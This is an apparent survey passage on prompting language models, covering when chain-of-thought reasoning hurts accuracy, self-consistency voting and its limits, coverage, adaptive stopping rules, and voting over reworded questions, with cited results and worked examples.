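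### When reasoning lowers accuracy

Psychologists have found tasks that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six of these tasks for language models and models that also take images. On three of the six, asking for written reasoning made the models much less accurate.

In the first task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. Chain-of-thought lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%; guessing would score 50%. Most of the other models lost between 2 and 9 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no loss. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly. Because these are different models, reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

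In the second task, recognising a face among similar ones, all six models tested did worse with reasoning. In the third, models had to learn labels that followed a general rule with exceptions. They needed up to 331% more rounds with reasoning, plausibly because they kept returning to the rule.

Reasoning did not consistently hurt accuracy on the other three tasks. It generally helped models detect logical contradictions, and models have seen far more formal logic than most people. It also helped them choose between options with many features, a task that strains human memory. It made little difference on a question about tilting glasses of water. Human difficulty with a task is therefore only a rough guide to whether reasoning will hurt a model. Liu and colleagues explain this by arguing that models share the limits of language, which describes faces and irregular patterns poorly, but not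 the limits of human memory.

Newer models that reason by default show similar losses. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense questions, found that extended thinking helped models interpret what a speaker meant but led them away from a correct first answer on some questions about everyday physics and trick wording. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that errors on questions about what other people believe were more common when the reasoning was longer. Hard questions could produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, but limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the errors, so the length itself probably caused some of them.

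In Kurtulush's experiment, asking for reasoning first lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score on the HumanEval programming problems by 28.7 points but raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score by 23.2 points. The smaller model's loss has no good explanation yet.

### Higher averages, less reliable answers

A model's average accuracy can rise even when it does worse on easy questions. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times under each prompt. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini's 4.4-point gain was not statistically significant.

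The researchers also counted the questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times. By this stricter measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points but Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2. Reasoning helped with hard questions but introduced occasional errors on easy ones.

These errors arise because sampled reasoning varies from one reply to the next. If a few of the model's possible chains of reasoning contain a slip, the model will usually, but no longer always, get the question right. Even a small drop in accuracy per reply greatly lowers the all-25 score. If each reply independently has a 97% chance of being correct, the chance that all 25 are correct is $0.97^{25}$, or about 47%. For a user who asks once, a larger gain on hard questions may justify a drop from 100% to 97% on easy ones. Voting over several replies can also remove many of the occasional slips.

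Reasoning also took time. For these models, step-by-step requests took 35% to 600% longer than direct ones, typically an extra 5 to 15 seconds.

The study included three models with built-in reasoning, which generate a chain of thought before they reply. The sentence raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It increased response time by 20% to 80%, or 10 to 20 seconds. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the gain rarely justifies the wait for such models. They also warn that telling a model without built-in reasoning to answer without explanation can lower its accuracy.

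### Why the trigger sentence now adds little

Developers now include large amounts of step-by-step reasoning in their models' training. Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already reasoned by default when given a suitable problem. This behavior can be hard to stop. According to the 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, some models keep reasoning even when the prompt gives them the correct answer.

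Pushkin and colleagues measured what prompting still adds on GSM8K for three models released in 2024. The French company Mistral trained Mathstral for mathematics. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are general models, but only Qwen2.5 has some emphasis on reasoning. For the two rows with worked examples, the table gives the best result from any set-up the researchers tried.

| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
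|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (free-form) | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Worked examples from the dataset | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| The model's own worked examples, written with the trigger sentence | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

The trigger sentence added 2.3 points each for Mathstral and Qwen2.5, compared with 30 for text-davinci-002 four years earlier. A 2.3-point gain is close to the smallest that a paired test on about 1,300 questions could reliably detect. Llama 3.1 still gained 14.1 points. It sometimes states an answer before working it out, as it did in the fruit-drink problem, and the trigger sentence prevents that.

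Developers have long used worked examples from the dataset when reporting their models' scores, but these examples lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 10 points even in the best of 20 set-ups. Pushkin and colleagues think such examples distract a model that can already reason, because it also has to imitate an unfamiliar style and format. Examples written by the models themselves avoided most of the loss, which supports this explanation. The researchers expect free-form answers to eventually beat the trigger sentence too, but in their results the sentence still helped all three models.

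Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about worked examples using a wider range of models. After they corrected the grading, adding examples rarely made recent models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions, more accurate than simply asking them to reason. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference, which suggests that the models made little use of the examples. Older or very small models, including LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, benefited from them. These models seem to have needed examples of how to reason, which newer models have already learned in training.

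Developers can now often use a setting, rather than a sentence in the prompt, to control a model's reasoning. *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 769 questions about quantum science. The trigger sentence mostly brought limited gains in ten models without built-in reasoning. GPT-4.1 gained the most but also became considerably more expensive to run. In models with built-in reasoning, raising the effort setting consistently improved accuracy. The first step up from minimal effort helped most, and further increases cost more for each point gained.

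### How fine-tuning absorbed the gain

A model may still depend on written reasoning even when the trigger sentence adds little to its accuracy. In Kurtulush's tests, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 91.1% on GSM8K with room to reason and 23.1% without. The model now writes its reasoning by default, so its starting accuracy already includes most of the benefit.

Here a prompt could reproduce part of what training later provided. With the trigger sentence, the general-purpose Llama 3.1 came within 2.4 points of Mathstral's free-form score. The two models have different origins, so this result doesn't measure how much of the gap the prompt closed, but it fits the idea that some of the advantage of specialised training comes from reasoning before answering. A prompt can ask for that reasoning but can't ensure that it is any good. On QuantumBench, many of the weaker models gained almost nothing from the trigger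 sentence, and most of the highest scores came from models trained to reason.

A model's training history also affects how to read comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning. Suppose a model scores 10% when it answers directly, 40% when a prompt asks it to reason, and 70% after training to reason unasked. Prompting closed half of the gap between 10% and 70%. Suppose a second comparison starts from the trained model, and the trigger sentence raises its score to 72% while further fine-tuning raises it to 80%. Prompting now closes only a fifth of the gap, because the trained model already reasons without being asked, which was the main benefit of the prompt. A report that prompting closed only a small share of the gap therefore means little unless readers know how the developer had trained the "original" model.

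## Sampling several answers and voting (self-consistency)

When a model reasons in writing, its mistakes tend to differ from one sampled reply to the next. Self-consistency removes many of them by having the model answer the same question several times and returning the most frequent answer. If the model's most common answer is wrong, though, voting makes the wrong answer more likely.

### Settings and early results

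Wang and colleagues use the same prompt for every reply and count only the final answers. The answer with the most votes wins, even without a majority. A developer can also collect votes from several wordings of the question.

The temperature has to be high enough for the replies to differ, which rules out greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues used 0.7 for PaLM and GPT-3 and 0.5 for two smaller models. For every model except GPT-3, they also sampled each token from only the 40 most probable. Other settings gave similar results on PaLM. They sampled 40 replies, but most of the gain usually came from the first few, and they suggest starting with 5 or 10.

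With zero-shot chain-of-thought, voting over 40 sampled answers raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% to 69.2%, close to the 70.1% that Kojima and colleagues report. Few-shot prompts, which include solved examples, scored 13.5 points higher without voting (56.5%) but only 5.2 points higher with it (74.4%). These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because much smaller models score around 90% on GSM8K with a single reply.

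Voting also recovered some accuracy that was lost when models wrote out their reasoning. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% when it answered directly, 81.0% with written reasoning, and 88.4% with a vote over several reasoned answers. At least some of the errors that reasoning introduced were therefore random.

### What the vote converges on

For a given question, prompt and temperature, let $p(a)$ be the probability that a single reply ends in answer $a$. The modal answer is the one with the highest $p(a)$. As the number of replies grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches $p(a)$, so the vote settles on the modal answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, with enough votes, accuracy on a whole benchmark levels off at the share of questions whose modal answer is correct, and further votes can't raise it.

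Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. If its other replies are spread over ten wrong answers at 7% each, the correct answer is the most common one, and a large enough vote will almost always select it. If 40% of its replies instead agree on one wrong answer, a large vote will almost always select that answer, reducing the chance of a correct result from 30% with a single reply to almost zero.

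Wrong answers are often scattered, so the correct answer can win the vote without a majority. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 replies from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, to each MATH-500 problem. More than half of the replies were correct on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%.

Voting over many samples selects the model's most common answer, so it can reproduce only some of the gains from fine-tuning. When the correct answer is already the most common one and fine-tuning only makes it more likely, voting over the original model's answers can achieve the same improvement. But if fine-tuning changes the most common answer from wrong to right, sampling more answers with the old prompt and voting on them won't reproduce that gain.

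How many votes it takes depends on the margin $\gamma$, the difference in probability between the modal answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if a question has $A$ possible answers, $m$ votes return the modal one with probability at least

$$1-(A-1)\,e^{-m\gamma^2/2}.$$

This bound overestimates the number of votes needed. For two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, it requires 150 votes to guarantee a 95% chance of returning the modal answer, when about 65 are enough. But it correctly implies that halving the margin roughly quadruples the number needed.

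### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. It has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 40. The binomial distribution gives the expected accuracy of a majority vote. With three votes, for instance, the majority is correct on a question from the larger group with probability $3\times0.6^2\times0.4+0.6^3=0.648$.

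| | One reply | 3 votes | 11 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 easier questions | 60.0% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 100% |
| The 40 harder questions | 30.0% | 21.6% | 7.8% | 0% |
| All 100 questions | 48.0% | 47.5% | 48.3% | 60% |

Voting changes the odds of a correct answer on every question here, but with 3 or 11 votes the gains and losses nearly cancel. A developer who tried only those two settings would probably conclude that voting does nothing. Average accuracy starts to climb only when accuracy on the harder questions can't fall much further. It reaches about 54% with 41 votes and 59% with 101.

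A different mix of questions gives the opposite pattern. If the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 45% chance on the rest, one reply scores 67.5%, three votes 69.9%, eleven votes 68.3% and unlimited votes 50%. Accuracy on the easy questions rises almost at once, while accuracy on the hard ones falls slowly. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments that found this rise and fall in voted accuracy as the number of replies grew. The best number of votes should therefore be measured on a development set.

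### Coverage

Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each reply to a question is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ replies is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Coverage rises towards 100% with more replies whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the most common answer is wrong. In the worked example, coverage is 82% with three replies and 99% with eleven, while voted accuracy stays near 48%.

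Bay and Yearick measured the gap between voting and coverage on replies that other researchers released. *Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, tested on two sets of hard competition problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and two easier sets (AMC 2023 and MATH-500).

| Model and questions | Replies per question | One reply | Vote | Coverage |
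|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Six reasoning models, AIME | 32 | 60.7% | 75.0% | 83.1% |
| Six reasoning models, AMC and MATH-500 | 32 | 93.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% |

With Llama-3.2-1B, the accuracy of voting levelled off after about 64 replies. At 256 replies, the sample for 43% of the problems included a correct answer, but the vote did not select it.

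High coverage is only useful if something can pick out the correct reply, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program. Coverage can also exaggerate what a model knows. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing reaches 99% coverage in 16 tries. Coverage therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of prompting, and a fair comparison with a fine-tuned model should use the voted score unless such a checker is available.

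### Most problems get worse, but the average rises

Multiple-choice science questions are hard for voting because their wrong options are designed to be plausible. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled at least 64 replies to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models without built-in reasoning, then compared the expected accuracy of one reply with that of a 64-reply vote on each question.

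| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one reply | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question (points) | 47 | 46 |
| Largest gain on one question (points) | 66 | 70 |

Both results can hold because the gains are larger than the losses. If a model has a chance $p$ of answering a question correctly, unlimited voting either lowers that chance to zero, a loss of $p$, or raises it to one, a gain of $1-p$. On hard questions $p$ is usually small, so the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

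For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its most common answer is wrong and each reply has a 20% chance of being right. On the other 40, its most common answer is right and each reply has a 55% chance of being right. A single reply per question scores 34% on average, about the same as Qwen2.5-7B. Voting over unlimited replies scores 40%, even though it lowers accuracy on the 60 questions from 20% to zero.

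The 56.6% figure makes voting look more harmful than it is, because it counts any fall in accuracy, however small. A question that the model gets right once in 64 tries counts as harmed when the vote removes that small chance. Voting is still the better choice for total accuracy here, although a gain of 3 or 4 points is small for 64 times as many replies. Llama-3-8B is also a weak test of voting, since its accuracy starts barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

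The losses would matter less if developers could tell in advance which questions to vote on. Bahuguna used the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question, and reached 48.6% accuracy for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high, because he used the same replies to choose the number of votes and to measure accuracy. He estimates that a perfect rule for choosing the number of votes could gain 10 to 14 points over a single reply.

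Agreement among the replies was a poor guide to whether the winning answer was correct. When at least three quarters of the replies agreed, the winning answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, and Llama did no better on these questions than on those with the least agreement. Bahuguna then tried accepting the winner of eight votes if it had at least a 75% share, and otherwise voting with 64. This used 63% of the samples needed for a full vote for Qwen and 71% for Llama, and accuracy stayed within 0.14 points of the full vote. Wang and colleagues, however, found a strong correlation between agreement and accuracy on GSM8K. How well agreement predicts accuracy therefore depends on the kind of question, and a developer should check it on labelled questions before relying on it.

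### Small votes against greedy decoding

Bahuguna compared the vote with a random reply, but many developers would otherwise use greedy decoding. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, made that comparison on models with up to a billion weights, with five votes per question. They counted the questions that the vote fixed and those that it broke:

$$\text{voted accuracy}=\text{greedy accuracy}+\text{share fixed}-\text{share broken}.$$

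Researchers tested two models, each in a standard and a compressed version, on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500. Voting changed 4% to 12.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 3% to 10.5% from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, the accuracy of the compressed Qwen-2.5-0.5B on MATH-500 fell from 12.5% to 9.5%.

That drop is weak evidence that voting hurts this model. Voting corrected 8 wrong answers and made 14 correct ones wrong. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time if voting made no difference. There is stronger evidence that voting made some correct answers wrong in every case.

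The modal answer may still have been correct in some of these losses. In 80% to 90% of them, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, and in about half, the correct answer was among the five. With so few votes, chance can decide the winner. More votes would fix the losses where the correct answer is modal, but not the others.

### When reasoning makes errors repeat

Voting depends on wrong answers differing from each other. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether built-in reasoning changes how much they differ. The study used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, open models that can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same weights. Any difference between the two modes must therefore come from the reasoning, not from separate training.

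He drew eight replies per question on five benchmarks and measured how often the errors matched. If $n$ replies to a question are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the collision index is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

This index estimates the chance that two wrong replies give the same answer. If three of five wrong replies give 12 and the other two give 15, the index is $(3\times2+2\times1)/(5\times4)=0.4$.

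Switching reasoning on raised the index for both models on all five benchmarks. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. This may have been partly because the reasoning mode got the easier questions right, so its remaining errors came from questions with one tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes had made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough such questions.

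One would expect voting to help less when errors repeat. At first sight it does: going from one reply to eight added 1.1 points on MATH-500 for models that reasoned and 3.5 for models that did not. (These averages also include models from two other families.) But the reasoning models had less room to improve. Althoubi divided each gain by the headroom, the distance from single-reply accuracy $A_1$ to 100%:

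$$\frac{A_8-A_1}{1-A_1}.$$

By this measure, voting recovered 25.0% of the headroom with reasoning and 24.9% without it. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models recovered more, 16.3% compared with 9.1%.

Reasoning makes a model's remaining errors more alike. This weakens voting, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which the model is mostly wrong, which helps it. For the two Qwen3 models, the average share of questions with fewer than half of the replies correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% with reasoning. A model with built-in reasoning can therefore still benefit from voting if its accuracy is well below 100%.

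Another way to deal with repeated errors is to give more weight to replies in which the model seems more confident. Althoubi tested seven such schemes on eight model set-ups and five benchmarks, 280 combinations in all. No combination significantly beat a plain vote after he corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five reached the usual significance level, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, so weighting could have raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points on average.

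Wang and colleagues had found a similar result in 2022. Weighting PaLM's votes on GSM8K by the average probability of each reply's tokens gave 74.1% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for a plain count. Bahuguna's measurements suggest why token probabilities help so little. When one of Qwen2.5-7B's replies disagreed with the majority, its chosen letter was typically still hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next option. Once the model had written its reasoning, it assigned almost all the probability to its conclusion, whether or not that conclusion was right. Confidence may still help reduce the number of samples needed, which Althoubi did not test.

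### Diminishing returns on newer models

Voting adds little when a model already answers nearly every question correctly. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Voting over 20 replies raised Flash-Lite's accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.4 points over a single reply. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.0% with one reply, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Token use grew almost in proportion to the number of replies.

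Loo sensibly concludes that developers should reserve voting for questions that a model cannot answer reliably in one attempt, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well voting works on such questions. Flash-Lite was tested on 250 questions, so a single answer changes its accuracy by 0.4 points. Pro gained 1.6 points on MATH-500, where it could have gained at most 2. Loo also had a second model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so the slight fall in Flash-Lite's MATH-500 accuracy beyond 15 replies may come from the second model's mistakes.

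Park and colleagues' results show more clearly that question difficulty matters. For the same six reasoning models, 32 votes added 14.3 points on the AIME problems and 2.7 on the easier sets. A small gain from voting on an old benchmark may therefore mean only that the benchmark has become too easy.

### Getting the same vote from fewer replies

Easy questions rarely need 40 replies. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method that draws replies one at a time and stops once they agree enough. A common stopping rule compares the number of votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, with the number for the runner-up, $v_2$. It initially assumes that every value of the leader's true share of the votes for these two answers is equally likely. Given the votes so far, that share has a Beta distribution with parameters $v_1+1$ and $v_2+1$. Sampling stops when the probability that the share exceeds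 one half passes a threshold.

If the first three replies agree, this probability is $1-0.5^4$, or about 94%. A fourth matching reply raises it to 97%, so a rule with a 95% threshold stops there. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews a simpler rule, which stops when all replies in a recent window agree. It also covers methods that divide a fixed total of replies among many questions, giving more to those that seem harder.

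Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, compared these rules on five models and five sets of mathematical and financial questions. They also tested their own method, which alternates between written reasoning and a short program that software runs to get the answer. It usually stops as soon as an answer from written reasoning matches one from a program.

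| Method | Average accuracy | Average replies |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy reply | 81.4% | 1 |
| Full vote | 84.6% | 40 |
| Stop when the leader is probably ahead | 84.6% | 7.2 |
| Stop when a window of replies agrees | 84.6% | 9.1 |
| Stop when reasoning and a program agree | 85.4% | 4.3 |

The mixed method needed only two replies for 78.6% of the questions. It works because the two kinds of solution tend to fail differently. Written reasoning is prone to arithmetic slips, while a program calculates correctly but may use the wrong formula. Stopping when two written solutions agreed gave lower accuracy. The method can't correct a misreading that both solutions share, such as treating a yearly pay rise as a one-time rise. It also requires a model that writes good programs. The prompts in these tests contained solved examples.

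Stopping early saves less on hard questions, where agreement comes slowly. Park and colleagues instead start all 32 replies and cut some short. At fixed points, their method records the votes of replies that have reached an answer. It then stops the unfinished replies that contain the most hesitation words, such as "Wait" and "perhaps". Wrong replies in their data were about three times as long as correct ones, so stopping a few long replies saves a lot of computation. The shortened vote used 28.8% less computation and matched the full one, right or wrong, in 3,580 of 3,600 cases. The hesitation words may not be essential, since stopping replies at random lowered accuracy by only about 0.4 points.

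Yang and colleagues save more computation by not voting on every question. Their method first produces a greedy reply and takes a vote only if the token probabilities suggest that the model was unsure. This cut computation by 36% to 79% and kept about 98% of the accuracy achieved by voting, although the error bars extend down to 76%.

Most of these methods try to predict the result of a full vote from less text. They reduce the compute needed for voting but do not change which answer the model gives most often.

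### Answers that cannot be counted

Voting works only if a program can tell when two answers match. Numbers and option letters are easy to compare once the program treats forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. But two good summaries of an article will almost never have the same wording, so each would get only one vote.

For free text, a language model can compare the replies. In universal self-consistency, as *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) describes it, the model that wrote the replies receives all of them in a numbered list and returns the number of the one most consistent with the rest. The researchers shorten each reply so that the list fits in the prompt, and use the first reply if the model does not return a readable number. The convergence result above does not apply to this method because it does not count votes, and the model can choose the wrong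 reply.

Programs that do the same job can also look completely different, but software can run them and compare their outputs. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) ran 64 candidate programs for each problem on a shared set of test inputs. They discarded any that crashed or ran out of time, then chose the program whose outputs most often matched those of the others. This vote doesn't require the correct outputs. Partial matches count too, so two programs that differ on one unusual input can still add to each other's scores.

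Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 30.8% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench with one program and 41.2% with the vote. At least one sampled program was correct for 48.9% of the problems, so the vote achieved more than half of the improvement possible with a perfect selector. Launer and colleagues took the test inputs from the benchmark, so a developer who has to generate them may see a smaller gain. They also used the votes as labels for further training, but wrong programs often agreed with each other, so some of those labels rewarded errors.

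## Rewording the question or the instruction with a language model

Voting settles on the answer a model gives most often to one particular wording of a question. A different wording can change which answer that is, so rewording can correct errors that extra votes would only confirm. Language models can write the new wordings themselves, and researchers use them in three ways:

- A model rewords each question before answering it. This can remove an ambiguity or bring out a detail that the original wording hides.
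- A model answers several rewordings of a question and takes a vote. This helps if different wordings lead to different errors.
- A model rewrites the instruction that goes with every question, and the developer keeps the version that scores best on labelled questions. A good instruction can add task rules that the answering model would not otherwise have followed.

### How much wording matters

In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one GSM8K problem 40 times in its original wording and 40 times in a rewording that GPT-3.5 had written. It answered correctly 5% of the time with the original wording and 100% of the time with the rewording. This problem was an extreme case. Across the dataset, 11.7% of rewordings raised the share of correct replies by more than 25 percentage points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25 points.

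Newer models are still sensitive to wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four benchmarks, filtered out rewordings that seemed to change the meaning, and tested 13 models without random sampling. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 points, but many answers to individual questions changed. GPT-4.1 scored 94% on GSM8K with the original wordings, yet it gave conflicting answers to different wordings of 15% of the questions.

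Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, proposed a measure of this sensitivity. Let $\theta$ be the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly. The chance that the model is right on both or wrong on both of two random wordings is

$$P_C=1-2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)],$$

where the average runs over questions. Suppose two models both score 80%. If one gets every wording of 80% of the questions right and every wording of the rest wrong, its $P_C$ is 1. If the other gets 80% of the wordings of each question right, its $P_C$ is only 0.68, and a rewording could rescue any of its errors. On 7,782 paraphrases written by people, consistency rose greatly with pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, but not with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore may not cure a model's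 sensitivity to wording.

### Rewording each question before answering

The simplest method is Rephrase and Respond, from 2023. The user asks the model, in a single prompt, to restate and expand the question and then answer it. In a two-step version, one run rewords the question, and a second run answers it with both wordings in the prompt. Restating the question can settle what a vague phrase means. For example, "even month" in "Was she born in an even month?" could refer to the month's number or to the number of days in it. Vaugrante and colleagues included this method in their replication, in which almost no technique made a significant difference.

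PRomPTed, a more elaborate method from Srivastava, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Instances Need More Care*, also uses the model's first attempt:

1. The answering model replies to the original prompt.
2. A rewriting model reads the prompt and the reply, explains what the prompt lacks, names the type of task and writes a new prompt.
3. The answering model replies to the new prompt.
4. The two models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rewriting model judges the reply correct, for at most three rounds.
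5. A program extracts the answer from the last reply.

In PRomPTed, the answering model gets no solved examples, but the rewriting model gets 16 examples of successful rewrites, which the researchers prepared using the correct answers. With GPT-4 in both roles, PRomPTed averaged 76.4% over 13 datasets, compared with 57.5% for the plain prompt and 70.2% for the trigger sentence "Let's think step by step". The averages combine very different tasks, including a test of harmlessness. The median gain over the trigger sentence was 4 points, and the gain on GSM8K was 0.8 points. On a task of joining the last letters of words, PRomPTed scored 58.2%, compared with 90.4% for the trigger sentence.

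These gains do not isolate the effect of rewording. Srivastava and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to facts and hints that the rewriting model added to the prompt. The method also gives the model more attempts at the question, and they did not compare it with a vote over the same number of replies.

In 2026, Faghih and colleagues tested a simpler version on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model wrote several rewordings and then its answer, all in one reply. The last two columns below give the share of attempted answers that were correct, calculated from the published percentages.

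| Model | Correct, plain | Correct, self-paraphrasing | Wrong, plain | Wrong, self-paraphrasing | Correct when attempted, plain | Correct when attempted, self-paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% | 12.3% | 39.5% | 68.2% | 19% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 18.4% | 25.5% | 18.9% | 45% | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.0% | 5.8% | 39.2% | 54.0% | 9% | 10% |
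| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 21% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 21.8% | 17% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% | 4.0% | 48.3% | 76.3% | 5% | 5% |

Accuracy rose for six of the seven models, and Faghih and colleagues conclude that self-paraphrasing helps models retrieve knowledge they already have. For most of the models, the rise is better explained by their declining fewer questions. GPT-3.5 gained 3 points in correct answers and almost 29 points in wrong ones, and telling it to always guess might have had the same effect. GPT-4.1 is the best evidence for the method, because its correct answers rose by 2.4 points while its wrong answers barely changed. This study also lacked a baseline with equal sampling, so a few extra replies to the original question might produce even that gain.

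### Voting over several wordings

Zhou and colleagues made the fairer comparison. Their method, Self-Consistency-over-Paraphrases, keeps the total number of answers fixed:

1. The model writes $K$ rewordings of the question.
2. It answers each rewording $N/K$ times with written reasoning, for a total of $N$ answers.
3. The most frequent of the $N$ answers wins.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time under each of three wordings. Under each wording it also gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, but this wrong answer is different for each wording. The other replies are scattered. A large vote on any one wording returns a wrong answer. If the model's replies to all three wordings count equally, the correct answer has 30% of the votes and each of the tempting wrong answers only about 13%, so the correct answer wins. With many replies, the vote settles on the answer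 with the highest average probability over the wordings,

$$\arg\max_a\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(a).$$

Rewording can change a model's most likely answer from wrong to right without changing its weights. It doesn't help if every wording produces the same error.

Zhou and colleagues used 40 answers per question throughout. The table gives their results for GPT-3.5, with about 300 questions in each set.

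| How the 40 answers were spread | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) | MATH | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the original wording | 76.3% | 66.9% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| All on one rewording | 72.2% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 48.4% |
| Five on each of eight rewordings | 79.3% | 68.1% | 59.5% | 55.6% |
| The same, with the rewordings modelled on helpful examples | 80.2% | 69.7% | 60.0% | 56.5% |

A single rewording lowered accuracy by about 4 points, while eight rewordings raised it by about 2 on average. The gain came from the variety, since the rewordings were on average worse than the originals. The method in the last row raised accuracy by almost 3 points, but it required eight examples of rewordings that had raised accuracy, and the researchers needed labelled problems to find them. None of these gains is convincing by itself on 300 questions, but Llama-2-70B improved on all four sets too.

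The paper also reports much larger gains on "hard" problems, where at most half of the replies to the original wording were correct. Those figures are misleading because the researchers selected these problems for low accuracy with the original wording. On GSM8K, even the single rewording raised accuracy on hard problems from 24.5% to 27.7%, although it lowered accuracy over the whole set.

In *Finding the Cracks*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Voting over 40 replies, ten for each of four wordings, beat voting over 48 replies to the original wording on all five benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The baseline may have been weak, though. It scored 80.6% on GSM8K with 48 replies, slightly less than Pushkin and colleagues got from the same model with one reply and the trigger sentence.

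Shi and colleagues' main method uses rewordings differently. The model first answers the original question with greedy decoding. The method then looks for a point in the reasoning where a different token would have been much more likely if the model had read a rewording of the question. It cuts the reasoning there and tries ten possible tokens. The model completes each version once under the original question and once under each rewording. The method picks the answer on which the reworded runs most often agree with the original run. Shi and colleagues call this paraphrase consistency.

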